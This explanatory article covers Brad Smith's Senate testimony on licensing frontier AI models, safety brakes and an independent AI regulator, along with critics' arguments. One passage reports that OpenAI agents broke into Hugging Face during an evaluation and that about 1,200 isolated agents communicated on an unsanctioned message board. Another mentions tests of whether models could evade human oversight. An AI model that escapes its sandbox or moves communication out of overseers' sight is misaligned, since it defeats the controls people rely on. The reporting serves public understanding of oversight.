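# Brad Smith's congressional testimony on AI licensing and an AI regulator

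## The two hearings and what led to them

Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, testified about artificial intelligence at two United States Senate hearings. On 12 September 2023 he told a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee that companies should need a government licence to release the most capable AI models, and that an independent agency should oversee them. On 8 May 2025 he told the Commerce Committee how the United States could win an "AI race", and he proposed no licence or regulator in his written statement. In 2026 he again called publicly for binding safety rules.

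Smith made the 2023 proposal on behalf of Microsoft, which would itself have needed some of the licences.

### Smith's job and Microsoft's business

Smith came to technology as a lawyer. In *Governing AI*, the podcast recording of his May 2023 speech, he recalled joining the Washington firm Covington & Burling in 1986 on condition that it let him have a personal computer on his desk. Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced him at the first hearing as leading Microsoft's work, and speaking for the company in public, on questions where technology and society meet: AI, cybersecurity, privacy and human rights, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). In Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), Smith mentioned that he and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, jointly sponsored the company's responsible-AI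 programme.

In his written statement for the first hearing, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) divided an AI service into three layers: the data centres that do the computing, the models that run in them, and the applications that people use. These layers make up the AI stack, and Microsoft had a business in each.

Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, rents out computing power. *Governing AI*, a policy paper Microsoft published in May 2023, describes a supercomputer west of Des Moines, Iowa, that the company built for the exclusive use of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It had more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, and OpenAI developed GPT-4, then its leading model, on Microsoft's equipment there. Microsoft was also a large investor in OpenAI. In January 2023 it announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in the company,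 following earlier ones in 2019 and 2021 (Microsoft, *Microsoft and OpenAI extend partnership*, 2023). OpenAI said at the time that Azure would remain its exclusive cloud provider, Rappler reported.

Microsoft's customers could use the Azure OpenAI Service to send prompts to GPT-4 and build the answers into their own products. It was still unclear whether Microsoft would train comparable models itself. In its July 2023 list of promises, *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, Microsoft (2023) referred to highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future". It already had its own applications, including Bing Chat and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

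Smith's proposals would therefore have affected Microsoft unevenly. Licences for AI data centres would have applied to it immediately, as would a duty to "know your customer", a rule borrowed from banking that requires a provider to establish who is using its service. Rules for deployers, the companies that put an AI system to use with customers or the public, would have covered Bing Chat. But the licence for the most capable models would have applied first to their developer, which in practice meant OpenAI, and would have affected Microsoft mainly as OpenAI's investor and cloud provider until Microsoft trained such a model itself.

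Microsoft might also have gained commercially, because Smith wanted developers to run these models only in licensed data centres, and Microsoft sold space in data centres that were likely to qualify. Smith anticipated this suspicion in his May speech. He imagined listeners saying that they had now worked out where Microsoft came into all this, and answered, "we fit in at every layer". He then argued that the scheme was not just for big companies, since start-ups would write applications and any company could build and operate its own data centre. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the Iowa machine, although Microsoft pointed out in its paper that running a finished model takes less specialised equipment than training one.

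### What a frontier model is, and what a licence is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. Most AI models in 2023 did one job, such as translating text or recognising patterns in images, and Smith saw no need for new legislation for these. The models he had in mind, which he also called "highly capable" models, do many jobs without special preparation, from drafting a mathematical proof to writing software. Developers train them on enormous datasets gathered from the internet. The trained models contain billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, whose interactions make the models' behaviour hard to predict. Smith wrote that developers can often find the limits of what such a model can do only in practice, for instance by releasing it to users under controlled conditions.

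A licence here means permission that a company must get from the government before it acts. Smith compared it with driving: "You can't drive a car until you get a license." An agency that grants licences can also refuse them, which is not possible under several milder arrangements discussed in the same debates.

Registration requires a company only to tell an authority what it has built or is running. Microsoft backed a national registry that would let the public look up where high-risk AI systems were in use, without requiring companies to get approval to run them. Under certification, an assessor checks a product or a company against a standard and vouches for the result. The certificate is optional unless a law makes it a condition of sale. Under self-attestation, the company itself vouches that it meets the standard. Smith suggested this for federal contractors, who would declare that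 they had implemented standards based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. A voluntary commitment, which is looser still, is a public promise that a company can break without losing the right to operate.

In 2023 Microsoft made voluntary commitments and also asked for a registry, self-attestation and licences, each aimed at a different class of system. Quotes from the company can therefore suggest that it supports mild measures or strict ones, depending on which system is under discussion.

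### From Altman's call to the senators' framework

On 16 May 2023, four months before Smith's September testimony, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a US or global agency for AI to the same Senate subcommittee, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). When a senator asked the witnesses for two or three reforms in plain English, Altman's first was a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist on the same panel, wanted a safety review before widespread release, like those of the Food and Drug Administration, so the idea of requiring government approval did not come only from industry.

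Nine days later Smith took up Altman's call at a Microsoft event in Washington. "We would benefit from a new agency here in the United States," Smith said, and he predicted that AI would come to need a licence much as aeroplanes and cars do. He also wanted the licensing to move quickly, so that it would not slow innovation. On the same day Microsoft published its policy paper, whose full title is *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. In it Microsoft endorsed Altman's proposal by name and supported a new regulator to put it into effect. The paper has five points:

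- build on government safety frameworks, NIST's above all;
- require safety brakes, meaning built-in ways to detect unintended behaviour in an AI system and switch it off, wherever AI controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid;
- fit the law to the layers of the AI stack, with licences for powerful models and for the data centres that host them;
- promote transparency, and give academics and nonprofit groups access to AI;
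- form partnerships between government and business to deal with the social problems that AI brings.

Licensing is part of the third point, which Smith said in his speech was the most substantive part of the paper. Microsoft promised to support enforcement and to help governments decide which models should need a licence and what a company should have to do to get one.

Altman and Smith were not independent supporters of licensing. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and it mentioned in the paper that "our colleagues at OpenAI" would soon have contributions of their own on these topics. Still, the endorsement shows that the company with the most to lose from a badly designed rule for OpenAI's models was willing to support the principle publicly.

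On 21 July 2023, at an event Smith attended, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from a group of leading AI companies, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Seven Tech Companies at White House Commit to Prevent AI Risks* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight pledges. The companies promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The last two pledges concern research on risks to society and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

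The pledges that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. The companies meant the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

Microsoft accepted all eight and added promises of its own. It promised to support a licensing regime for highly capable models and a know-your-customer rule for AI services, so by July it had made a written commitment to the licensing it had earlier backed in a speech. The same list shows how Microsoft divided responsibility with its partner, OpenAI. Microsoft would refer customers to OpenAI's own red-teaming results for OpenAI's models, and would bring in independent experts before releasing highly capable models that it trained itself.

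Then came the document that Smith had to respond to in September. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced their framework for an AI law on 8 September, four days before the hearing, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). It fills a single page, and it is an outline, not a bill. In the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, the two senators proposed the following:

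- Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would come under a licensing regime. They would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, look after their data properly and report harmful incidents.
- An independent oversight body would run the regime. It could audit applicants, and it would report on technical developments and on economic effects such as changes in employment. Strong conflict-of-interest rules would keep its staff from drifting into the service of the industry.
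- AI companies would face legal liability, both to the oversight body and to people who sued them, for breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI.
- Export controls, sanctions and other legal limits would restrict the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries engaged in gross human rights violations.
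- Developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. Users would have a right to know that they were dealing with an AI, providers would mark deepfakes, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and incidents.
- Companies using AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer them review by a human. Consumers would have control over their personal data, and strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

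The senators' proposal is short and leaves much open. They wrote that companies should "register" with the oversight body, and in the next sentence mentioned licensing requirements, so it is unclear how often the body was meant to refuse a company. They gave GPT-4 as an example of a model the rules would cover, although the White House pledges applied only to more powerful models. Smith welcomed their mention of safety brakes, by which he meant a mechanism for shutting a system down, but the senators' examples were notices and human review.

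### The hearings

Blumenthal opened the first hearing at 2:35 p.m. on 12 September 2023, as chair of the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Hawley was the senior Republican. It was the third hearing in their series, and Blumenthal said, "Our interest is in legislation". He said there would be regulation and the only question was "how soon and what". He hoped for a law by the end of the year.

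Smith testified alongside William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Dally accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing or certification, but he dismissed uncontrollable general-purpose AI as science fiction. He also said that no company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. Hartzog thought audits, assessments and certifications were necessary but only "half measures", and he wanted Congress to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all. Smith told the senators that Hartzog was right about half measures. He also asked them to write rules both for companies that "develop AI, like Microsoft" and for companies that "deploy AI, like Microsoft".

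Hawley thanked Smith for answering questions in public, since other industry leaders were due to gather the next day. But he also called the company representatives "corporatists". He said he had no doubt that AI would benefit their companies, but he wanted to be sure it would benefit the American people.

The second hearing took place before the full Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 8 May 2025. Its official record is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). The chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that America "has to beat China in the AI race". He wanted Congress to repeat its light-touch approach to the internet in the 1990s, and promised a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, from Microsoft's home state of Washington, also spoke of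 winning, but through public research funding, wide exports of American chips, and standards. She regretted that AI bills from the committee had stalled the year before.

Altman testified again, this time alongside Smith. The other two witnesses were Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. All four came from companies that sell some part of the AI stack, and nobody on the panel filled the role Hartzog had played in 2023.

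In his opening statement, Cruz criticised President Biden's executive order on AI for laying the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and certifications. He said some of his colleagues wanted a testing regime and government guidance on best practices, and added, "Many in the industry foolishly have supported such paternalism." He named no one, but two of the four witnesses had asked the Senate for considerably stricter measures in 2023.

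## What would need a licence

Smith wanted the law to set different duties for companies at each of the three layers of the AI stack. In his written statement for the September 2023 hearing, he backed licences for models and data centres and relied mainly on existing law for applications.

### Rules for each layer

AI can most directly harm people through applications, because that is how they deal with it. Smith thought existing law already covered most of these harms. For example, a bank may not refuse someone a mortgage because of race or gender, whether or not it uses AI to assess applicants. Regulators and courts would have to learn how to apply existing statutes to AI systems. At the hearing he went further and told Blumenthal that "certain applications that are highest risk" should need a licence too, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He did not explain how that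 fitted with relying on existing law.

Smith thought it appropriate for Congress to "consider" a licensing regime for developers of highly capable AI models. He wrote that the risks were too important, and their scale too hard to know, to leave to self-regulation. A developer might have to notify the regulator before a large training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data), look for dangerous or unexpected abilities, and have both its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. It would also share safety information with the regulator and might have to monitor the model after release. The regulator could restrict a release according to the remaining risk. Smith also wanted like-minded countries to accept one another's safety evaluations, as they do for aircraft. He introduced most of these conditions with "may", so they are possible requirements for a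 licence.

A data-centre operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, know its customers, and be able to stop a model that was controlling a critical system. In its May 2023 paper, Microsoft called these data centres "an effective control point", because the most capable models need huge amounts of computing power and specialised chips. It suggested that operators report any job large enough to be a major training run, so that a regulator could investigate. The data-centre licence would make the model licence enforceable, because a developer who ignored the rules would struggle to find anywhere to train.

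### Safety brakes and the duties to know

Smith took the idea of a safety brake from the lift. Elisha Otis invented a brake that caught the car if the cable failed, and building codes later required one. For AI that controls critical infrastructure, Smith proposed four steps:

- Regulators would define which systems need a brake. They could start with highly capable systems that affect large networks, handle physical inputs or outputs, run at least partly on their own, and could cause large-scale harm if they failed.
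- Developers would build the brake into the system's design.
- Deployers would test the system periodically and prove that they could operate the brake.
- The system would run only in a licensed data centre, whose operator could intervene if the first brake failed.

A chatbot that answers a power company's customers would not need a licence, as Microsoft gave customer service as an example of a low-risk use. Smith conceded that few AI systems in 2023 had the kind of control that would require a brake, but he wanted the rules ready early. He returned to the idea in 2026 and called for an emergency brake.

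Microsoft asked in its paper whether a capable enough AI could work around the brake. It answered that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested two early-2023 models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and found that neither was capable enough to evade human oversight. Microsoft accepted that testing had to continue. This is a reason to want the model licence as well as the brake, because tests before release are the most likely way to learn that a model can defeat the brake.

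Smith grouped three further duties under the label "KY3C", for customer, cloud and content. Data-centre operators, and in some cases developers and application providers, would have to know who was using a highly capable model, at least for sensitive purposes. Developers would have to "know the cloud", which meant running their models only in licensed data centres. Deployers would have to use watermarks or provenance technology (a record of where a file came from) to tell people when AI had made or altered an image, recording or video, at least where deception could do significant harm.

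Applied strictly, the cloud duty would end the open release of highly capable models, because a developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot know where people will run it. Smith did not spell this out. He listed the effect on open-source models among the details Congress had to consider, but he proposed no exemption.

### Senator Ossoff's questions

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Smith whether a law would require a licence to train a model, to sell access to it, or to buy and use it. Smith replied that the answer might vary, but "mostly I would say it should be a license to deploy". He added that a developer might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended, so that the authority could follow the work as it might follow the building of a new airliner.

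That left "deploy" ambiguous. Ossoff asked whether Microsoft would need a licence to put a GPT model into Office, or whether OpenAI would need one to offer the model to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter. He compared OpenAI to Boeing and Microsoft to United Airlines. Boeing cannot sell United a new aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it as safe.

Smith's position had shifted a little over the year. In May, Microsoft wrote of a licence "to develop or deploy" a model. In his written statement, Smith wanted licensing to secure safety in both development and deployment. At the hearing he was firmer that licences were needed ("Let's require licenses for advanced AI models") but less strict about when they would apply. If developers need a licence to train, the authority can stop a dangerous model from being created. If they need only give notice of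 training, the authority can still keep the model off the market, but someone could steal or leak it, or its developer could use it in-house.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), made an early case for licensing frontier models. Under its proposal, a developer would get a licence for wide deployment by showing that it met safety standards. According to the summary in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), the proposal also said that a licence for development might be necessary, with conditions such as protection against theft and a risk assessment before training. People from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among those behind the proposal, but according to a note in *Frontier AI Regulation*, their involvement did not mean that their employers endorsed it.

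The comparison with aircraft is weaker than Smith made it sound. An aircraft has one purpose, and inspectors know what can go wrong with it. Guha and colleagues argue that crash tests for cars are useful because they imitate real crashes, whereas nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, found a similar problem with copying drug approval, since it is hard to define the product that the agency would approve. Even in aviation, certification can miss faults. The Boeing 737 MAX, which Blumenthal cited as an example of other countries following America's lead on safety, had been certified before crashes forced a redesign.

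### From a training run to a power grid

Smith called his imaginary future model "GPT-12". He did not describe how the whole scheme would apply to it, but his proposals are detailed enough to work this out.

Suppose OpenAI wants to train GPT-12. It notifies the authority and uses a data centre whose operator holds a licence. If Congress has adopted Microsoft's reporting idea, the operator also reports the training run, so the authority has a second source. OpenAI pauses at checkpoints to look for dangerous abilities, and notifies the authority again when training ends.

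OpenAI's staff and outside experts then test the model. If they find that it gives real help to someone attacking a computer network, the authority could refuse the licence or restrict the release, perhaps to customers whose identity the data-centre operator has checked. Once the authority is satisfied, OpenAI can offer GPT-12 to other companies while continuing to monitor the model in use.

Suppose a power company wants to use GPT-12 to balance supply and demand across its grid. This use meets all four of the suggested criteria for a safety brake, so the model's own licence is not enough. Whoever builds the control system must include a brake, the power company must show that its engineers can use it, and the data centre must have a separate way to intervene. Under Smith's written statement, the power company needs no licence unless it also runs the data centre, but by what he said at the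 hearing, it might need one as the operator of a very high-risk application. None of these requirements applies when an employee uses GPT-12 to draft letters.

A licensing authority would need a rule for when an updated model counts as a new product and needs a new licence, because an update can change a model's behaviour and its weaknesses, as Guha and colleagues point out. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already faces this problem with medical devices that contain AI, and has explored letting one approval cover a set of planned changes. Smith proposed monitoring models after release, which might reveal a bad update, but he gave no rule for when to reopen the licence.

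### The small model that does four things

Ossoff had also asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at any given time or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith said GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well and is fairly easy to regulate because few models like it exist. He then described a case that is difficult for his own scheme, in which an academic uses fewer chips and less data to build an open-source model. The model does only four things well, but someone could use it to create the next virus to spread around the world.

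Microsoft had proposed to begin with a threshold based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If Congress set the line just below GPT-4, the academic's model would need no licence because it used far less compute. A threshold based on training cost would also miss it, as would a definition that requires a model to be good at many tasks, which was part of how Smith described highly capable models. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* includes the related objection that licensing is especially insufficient when it applies only above a certain scale.

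Microsoft knew that compute was an imperfect measure and wanted to replace it "in short order" with a threshold based on dangerous capabilities. That threshold would in principle cover the academic's model, but someone would first have to test the model, and the authority might not know it existed because the training run was too small to report.

Something close to Smith's example had already happened in chemistry. Guha and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers ran a drug-discovery model on their own server. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. The model was not a large language model, and a licensing threshold designed around GPT-4 would not have covered it.

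Guha and colleagues conclude that governments may do better to control the laboratories and materials that a weapon requires. They also found that Wikipedia gave pointers substantially similar to those chatbots gave students in an exercise on causing a pandemic. That comparison is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026, but their argument for controlling laboratories and materials does not depend on it.

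Smith answered that Microsoft was building safety controls into its data centres so that people could run open-source models there without being able to misuse them. These controls only affect people who choose to use such a data centre, and someone who wants to make a virus can download the model and run it elsewhere.

### Dally's alternative

William Dally of Nvidia thought the law should regulate AI models according to their use. He told Ossoff that a model that decides on a medical procedure needs strict rules, while one that controls a building's temperature does not, because the worst outcome is some discomfort and a higher bill. In *Testimony of Bill Dally*, Dally (2023) wrote that driving, medicine, banking and other risky activities already require licences, and that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements as well". He was more guarded in his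 spoken testimony, saying "could" instead of "should".

His approach has a good precedent. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, according to Guha and colleagues, so the United States was already licensing AI where the use was known.

Dally's objection to controlling the models themselves was practical. The parameters of even a very large model fit on a big USB drive, he said, and people can train models in any country. "If people can't create them here, they'll create them somewhere else." He therefore thought government could regulate use and deployment but would find it hard to regulate creation. Dally used "deployment" to mean putting a model to a particular use, whereas Smith's licence to deploy concerned a developer's release of a model to others.

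His claim that no country or company controlled a chokepoint relied on other firms in America, Asia and Europe being able to make the chips. He argued that buyers who could not get Nvidia's chips would go to these rivals, programmers would then write their software for the rival chips, and the United States would lose its lead. Nvidia had an obvious interest in this argument because it sold the chips that export controls would restrict. Smith disagreed in the hearing. He thought that American strength in chips, cloud services and models gave the government leverage, and that export controls could tie the three together.

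Each of them was right about a different kind of model. Governments could watch the few data centres able to train a GPT-4, but almost any research group could train the four-task model. Smith's scheme therefore works only as long as models with dangerous abilities remain expensive to train.

Dally dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction because, he argued, an AI stays where people put it and can affect only what its outputs connect to, so a human can always stand between the model and any serious harm. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. This disproved Dally's assurance that an AI "resides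 exactly where we put it", though it was not the permanent loss of control he had dismissed.

Even in that 2023 statement, he accepted that frontier models might have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities" and that developers should not release them before they were safe. This is hard to reconcile with regulating by application alone, because a regulator who judges a model by its intended use will not be looking for abilities that nobody intended.

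### Enforcement and incumbents

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) argued that licensing would fail because training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They also cited Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, which its developers trained on 384 graphics chips in 60 days. At the hourly prices they quote, those roughly 553,000 chip-hours would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They put the cost at under $1 million, which implies a price near the bottom of the range, though a bulk buyer might well get one.

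They wrote that malicious developers would ignore the law, and that governments would need ever more surveillance of data centres to catch them. Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor on the panel, had the same worry about any attempt to track the whole chain of AI development. When Ossoff asked how anyone could police a small model on an offline device, Smith pointed to banking. He said that although "nothing is perfect", know-your-customer rules had done a lot of good against criminal and terrorist money for 30 years.

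Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing only the most powerful models would delay the spread of an ability by a few years at most. That is a strong objection if the aim is to prevent anyone from ever having that ability, but a weaker one to Smith's proposal, which was to license the frontier models of each period. A licence could still require developers to test those models before release, and a few years' warning of a dangerous ability would help the people who have to defend against it.

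They also complained that licensing would concentrate power in a handful of companies, and they saw the lobbying for it as attempted regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests. Although a licence that anyone can evade would protect nobody's market share, this complaint and the claim that nobody could enforce the rules can both be true if small law-abiding companies pay the costs of licensing while criminals and foreign developers do not.

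Guha and colleagues also expected licensing to favour established firms. They drew on the drug industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion. Most of that presumably goes on research and clinical trials, some of which companies would pay for anyway, so the figure is better evidence of how much it can cost to enter a market with strict approval than of what the approval itself costs.

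Smith also voiced this concern. He told Ossoff that licences must not be so hard to get that "only a small number of big companies can get it". After the hearing he told GeekWire that such a regime "would be a huge step backwards". OpenAI's co-founders similarly wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, Quartz (2023) reported, though it was unclear which models that meant.

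Licensing also had support outside the industry. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the institute and Encode Justice, another advocacy group, backed a tiered federal system like the senators'. The Constitution does not rule out licensing. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment may protect a model's algorithms or outputs to some extent but does not prevent regulation. The government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because that determines when the developer is owed a fair procedure.

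Smith's plan would meet his own test better at the application layer than at the model layer. A start-up that only writes applications would never need a model licence. A small company that wanted to compete with OpenAI would have to pay for outside testing, monitoring and space in a licensed data centre before it earned anything from its model. In his written statement, Smith proposed no lower fees or lighter procedure for such a company, and no deadline for the authority's decision.

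## What the regulator would do, and whether that would be enough

Smith wanted an independent agency to issue the licences. He largely accepted the powers that Blumenthal and Hawley had outlined for it, and also suggested how it should deal with companies, other regulators and foreign governments.

### The agency's powers and its limits

In his written statement, Smith supported the auditing and monitoring powers in the senators' framework. He suggested that the agency might follow the technology best "in partnership with licensees". This is practical because developers are usually the first to learn what a new model can do. But an agency that learns about AI mainly from the companies it regulates may come to share their views. The senators wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules to prevent that, but Smith did not mention them.

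Smith cited the International Civil Aviation Organization as a precedent for like-minded countries accepting each other's safety evaluations. Its common standards allow an aeroplane to fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. Mutual acceptance would save developers from repeating the same tests in every country, but one careless evaluator could let a dangerous model into every country in the group.

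Blumenthal asked whether a licensing regime and an oversight body would be enough. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Smith answered that licensing was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but could not deal with every issue, and that it would be a mistake to rely on a single agency. Smith said the FDA, for example, should still approve drugs, so it would need to be able to assess AI itself. He wanted every agency that enforces the law or protects people's rights to have the same ability. Blumenthal agreed, but said the new body would also adapt the rules of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and write new ones where those fell short.

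Suppose a hospital wants to use a frontier model to recommend treatments. The new agency would decide whether the developer could release the model, and the FDA would decide whether the medical product built on it was safe. In his statement, Smith did not specify which agency could order the developer to fix a dangerous error if the FDA traced it to the model. He also left open who would appoint the agency's leaders, how Congress would fund it, and what penalties it could impose.

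### Purchasing rules and Section 230

Some of Smith's proposals needed no new agency. One was self-attestation by federal contractors, modelled on the cybersecurity rules they already have to follow. It would apply at first to systems that could significantly affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. NIST would open an office to advise other agencies on its AI Risk Management Framework, and the government's purchasing and budget offices would draft standard contract terms.

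Congress could do all this without first deciding what counts as a frontier model. But the companies would be vouching for their own compliance, and a company that sold nothing to the government would have no new duty. Microsoft had already promised to follow the NIST framework and to attest to its customers that it was doing so, so the rule would have required little more of it.

Smith also supported replacing Section 230 for AI. Section 230 shields websites from liability only for information that someone else provided, such as a user's defamatory post. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it is doubtful whether the company that runs it has the same protection. The senators' framework would have settled this by excluding AI from Section 230 and letting people sue for harm.

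Smith wrote that Congress should replace Section 230 with approaches that were "a better fit for AI technology", but he did not describe them. His wording allows for a replacement that exposes AI companies fully to lawsuits or one that gives them a new, narrower protection. He was therefore closer to the senators on ending the old rule than on what should replace it.

### Hartzog's half measures

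Woodrow Hartzog thought Congress risked adopting useful but weak rules and then stopping. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), he argued that industry had led most AI policy so far, and he explained what each of the remedies it favoured would fail to address.

He began with transparency. A person who learns that an AI system rejected their job application may still have no way to challenge the decision. Disclosure helps only if the law also gives someone the power to change or stop the system.

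Reducing bias requires deciding what makes a system fair. People disagree about that, and Hartzog wanted lawmakers to decide it instead of companies. Even a fair system can be dangerous, because facial recognition that works equally well on everybody is a better surveillance tool.

Ethical principles fail because nobody enforces them. Hartzog wrote that companies readily promise to avoid practices that were never part of their business but say little about the dubious ones that make money. In his written testimony, he added individual control as a fourth half measure. People who face endless requests for consent tend to click "I agree" on screens the companies design. This criticism also applies to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which promised consumers control over their personal data.

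In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues wanted lawmakers to "start drawing substantive lines". At the hearing, Hartzog proposed three kinds of line. First, he said the law should regulate how companies design AI systems. He rejected the idea that there are no bad AI systems, only bad users, because a design makes some uses easier than others. Product liability law already holds manufacturers responsible for defective designs, and he wanted courts to treat AI the same way.

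Second, companies should owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to people who are vulnerable to their systems. American law has long imposed such duties where one party depends on another, as a client depends on a lawyer. A duty of loyalty would stop a company from serving itself at the user's expense, for instance by designing a chatbot to keep a lonely person talking in order to show them more ads.

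Third, Hartzog said Congress should ban some uses of AI, including emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public places, predictive policing and social scoring. His main evidence was the history of facial recognition. Lawmakers and companies had tried transparency, ethical principles, bias reduction and consent, but companies kept collecting images of people's faces from the internet. Hawley gave the example of Smith's own company, Microsoft, which he said had released a database of 10 million faces in 2016 without the people's consent and had taken three years to withdraw it. This history is good evidence that milder measures failed, but it does not show that only a ban would work. Hartzog acknowledged that there was room for debate about whether any technology is too dangerous to use at all.

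Late in the hearing, he defined a half measure as something that is necessary but not sufficient, and that risks giving people the illusion that they have done enough. The "pivotal point", he said, is that a half measure "doesn't really disrupt the business model and the financial incentives" that caused the problem.

By this definition, a licensing agency could be a half measure or a full one. Hartzog supported licensing as a way to make companies prove they deserved trust before entering the market, and he thought a new federal agency could coordinate the work. But he wanted licensing combined with substantive duties and strong liability. An agency that can refuse a licence controls whether a company earns anything from its model, which gives the company a strong reason to make the model safe. If the agency instead approves everyone who completes the required tests, companies will treat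 the tests as a routine cost and otherwise carry on as before.

Most of the conditions Smith suggested were procedural, such as giving notice of training runs and testing models before release. The exception was the power to restrict a release, which could change how companies handle the most dangerous models if the agency were willing to use it. That power would do little about surveillance or manipulation, because a model can pass every safety test and still be used in an application that exploits its users. Smith relied mainly on existing law to address those harms.

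### How far Smith agreed

Smith endorsed Hartzog's phrase at the end of his opening statement, before Hartzog had spoken, and then told the senators, "Let's go forward as you have recommended." He was treating their framework as sufficient.

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she did not know what avoiding half measures meant for a technology that people could use for anything. Smith replied that "we have to define what's a full measure and what's a half measure", but he bet that everyone could agree half measures were not good enough, which is easy to agree with while the term is undefined.

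They partly agreed on design, because Smith's safety brake is a compulsory design rule. But he proposed no duty of loyalty and no ban on any kind of AI system. He told Hawley that Microsoft tightly limited the use of its facial recognition in China and that he did not mind if the United States was not a leader in that technology, but he did not ask Congress to prohibit it.

Smith and Hartzog were closer on election deepfakes. Smith preferred to relabel an altered video of a candidate, because taking it down would make Microsoft a censor. Hartzog was also nervous about banning political speech, though he worried that disclosure alone would be a half measure.

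Smith was commenting on the senators' framework, which included neither a duty of loyalty nor the bans Hartzog wanted. He supported most of the framework, including licensing, and so went well beyond the voluntary promises Hartzog was criticising. But he did not endorse the substance of Hartzog's proposals.

### The minimum age for Bing Chat

Hawley wanted to know what Microsoft would do before any law passed. He asked how old children had to be to use Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. Smith was not sure and accepted Hawley's figure of 13. He said Microsoft had age verification, typically involving a parent's permission, but he could not remember exactly how it worked.

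Later Hawley asked Smith to commit on the spot to a higher age and to a check parents could rely on. Smith joked that his colleagues' one rule for him was not to make news without talking to them first. "But you're the boss," Hawley said. Smith offered to go back and discuss the right age, but he did not agree that 13 was necessarily too young. He described a South Korean plan for digital textbooks with AI tutors, and said he did not want to stop an eighth grader from getting help with algebra.

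Hawley replied that he was asking about Bing Chat, not tutors, and that earlier that year Bing Chat had urged a *New York Times* writer to leave his wife. Smith said the writer had spent two hours trying to break a system that only 20,000 people could then use, and that Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day. Hawley took this to mean that Microsoft would learn from its failures with children, and he did not want them to be "guinea pigs". He asked why parents should trust the company.

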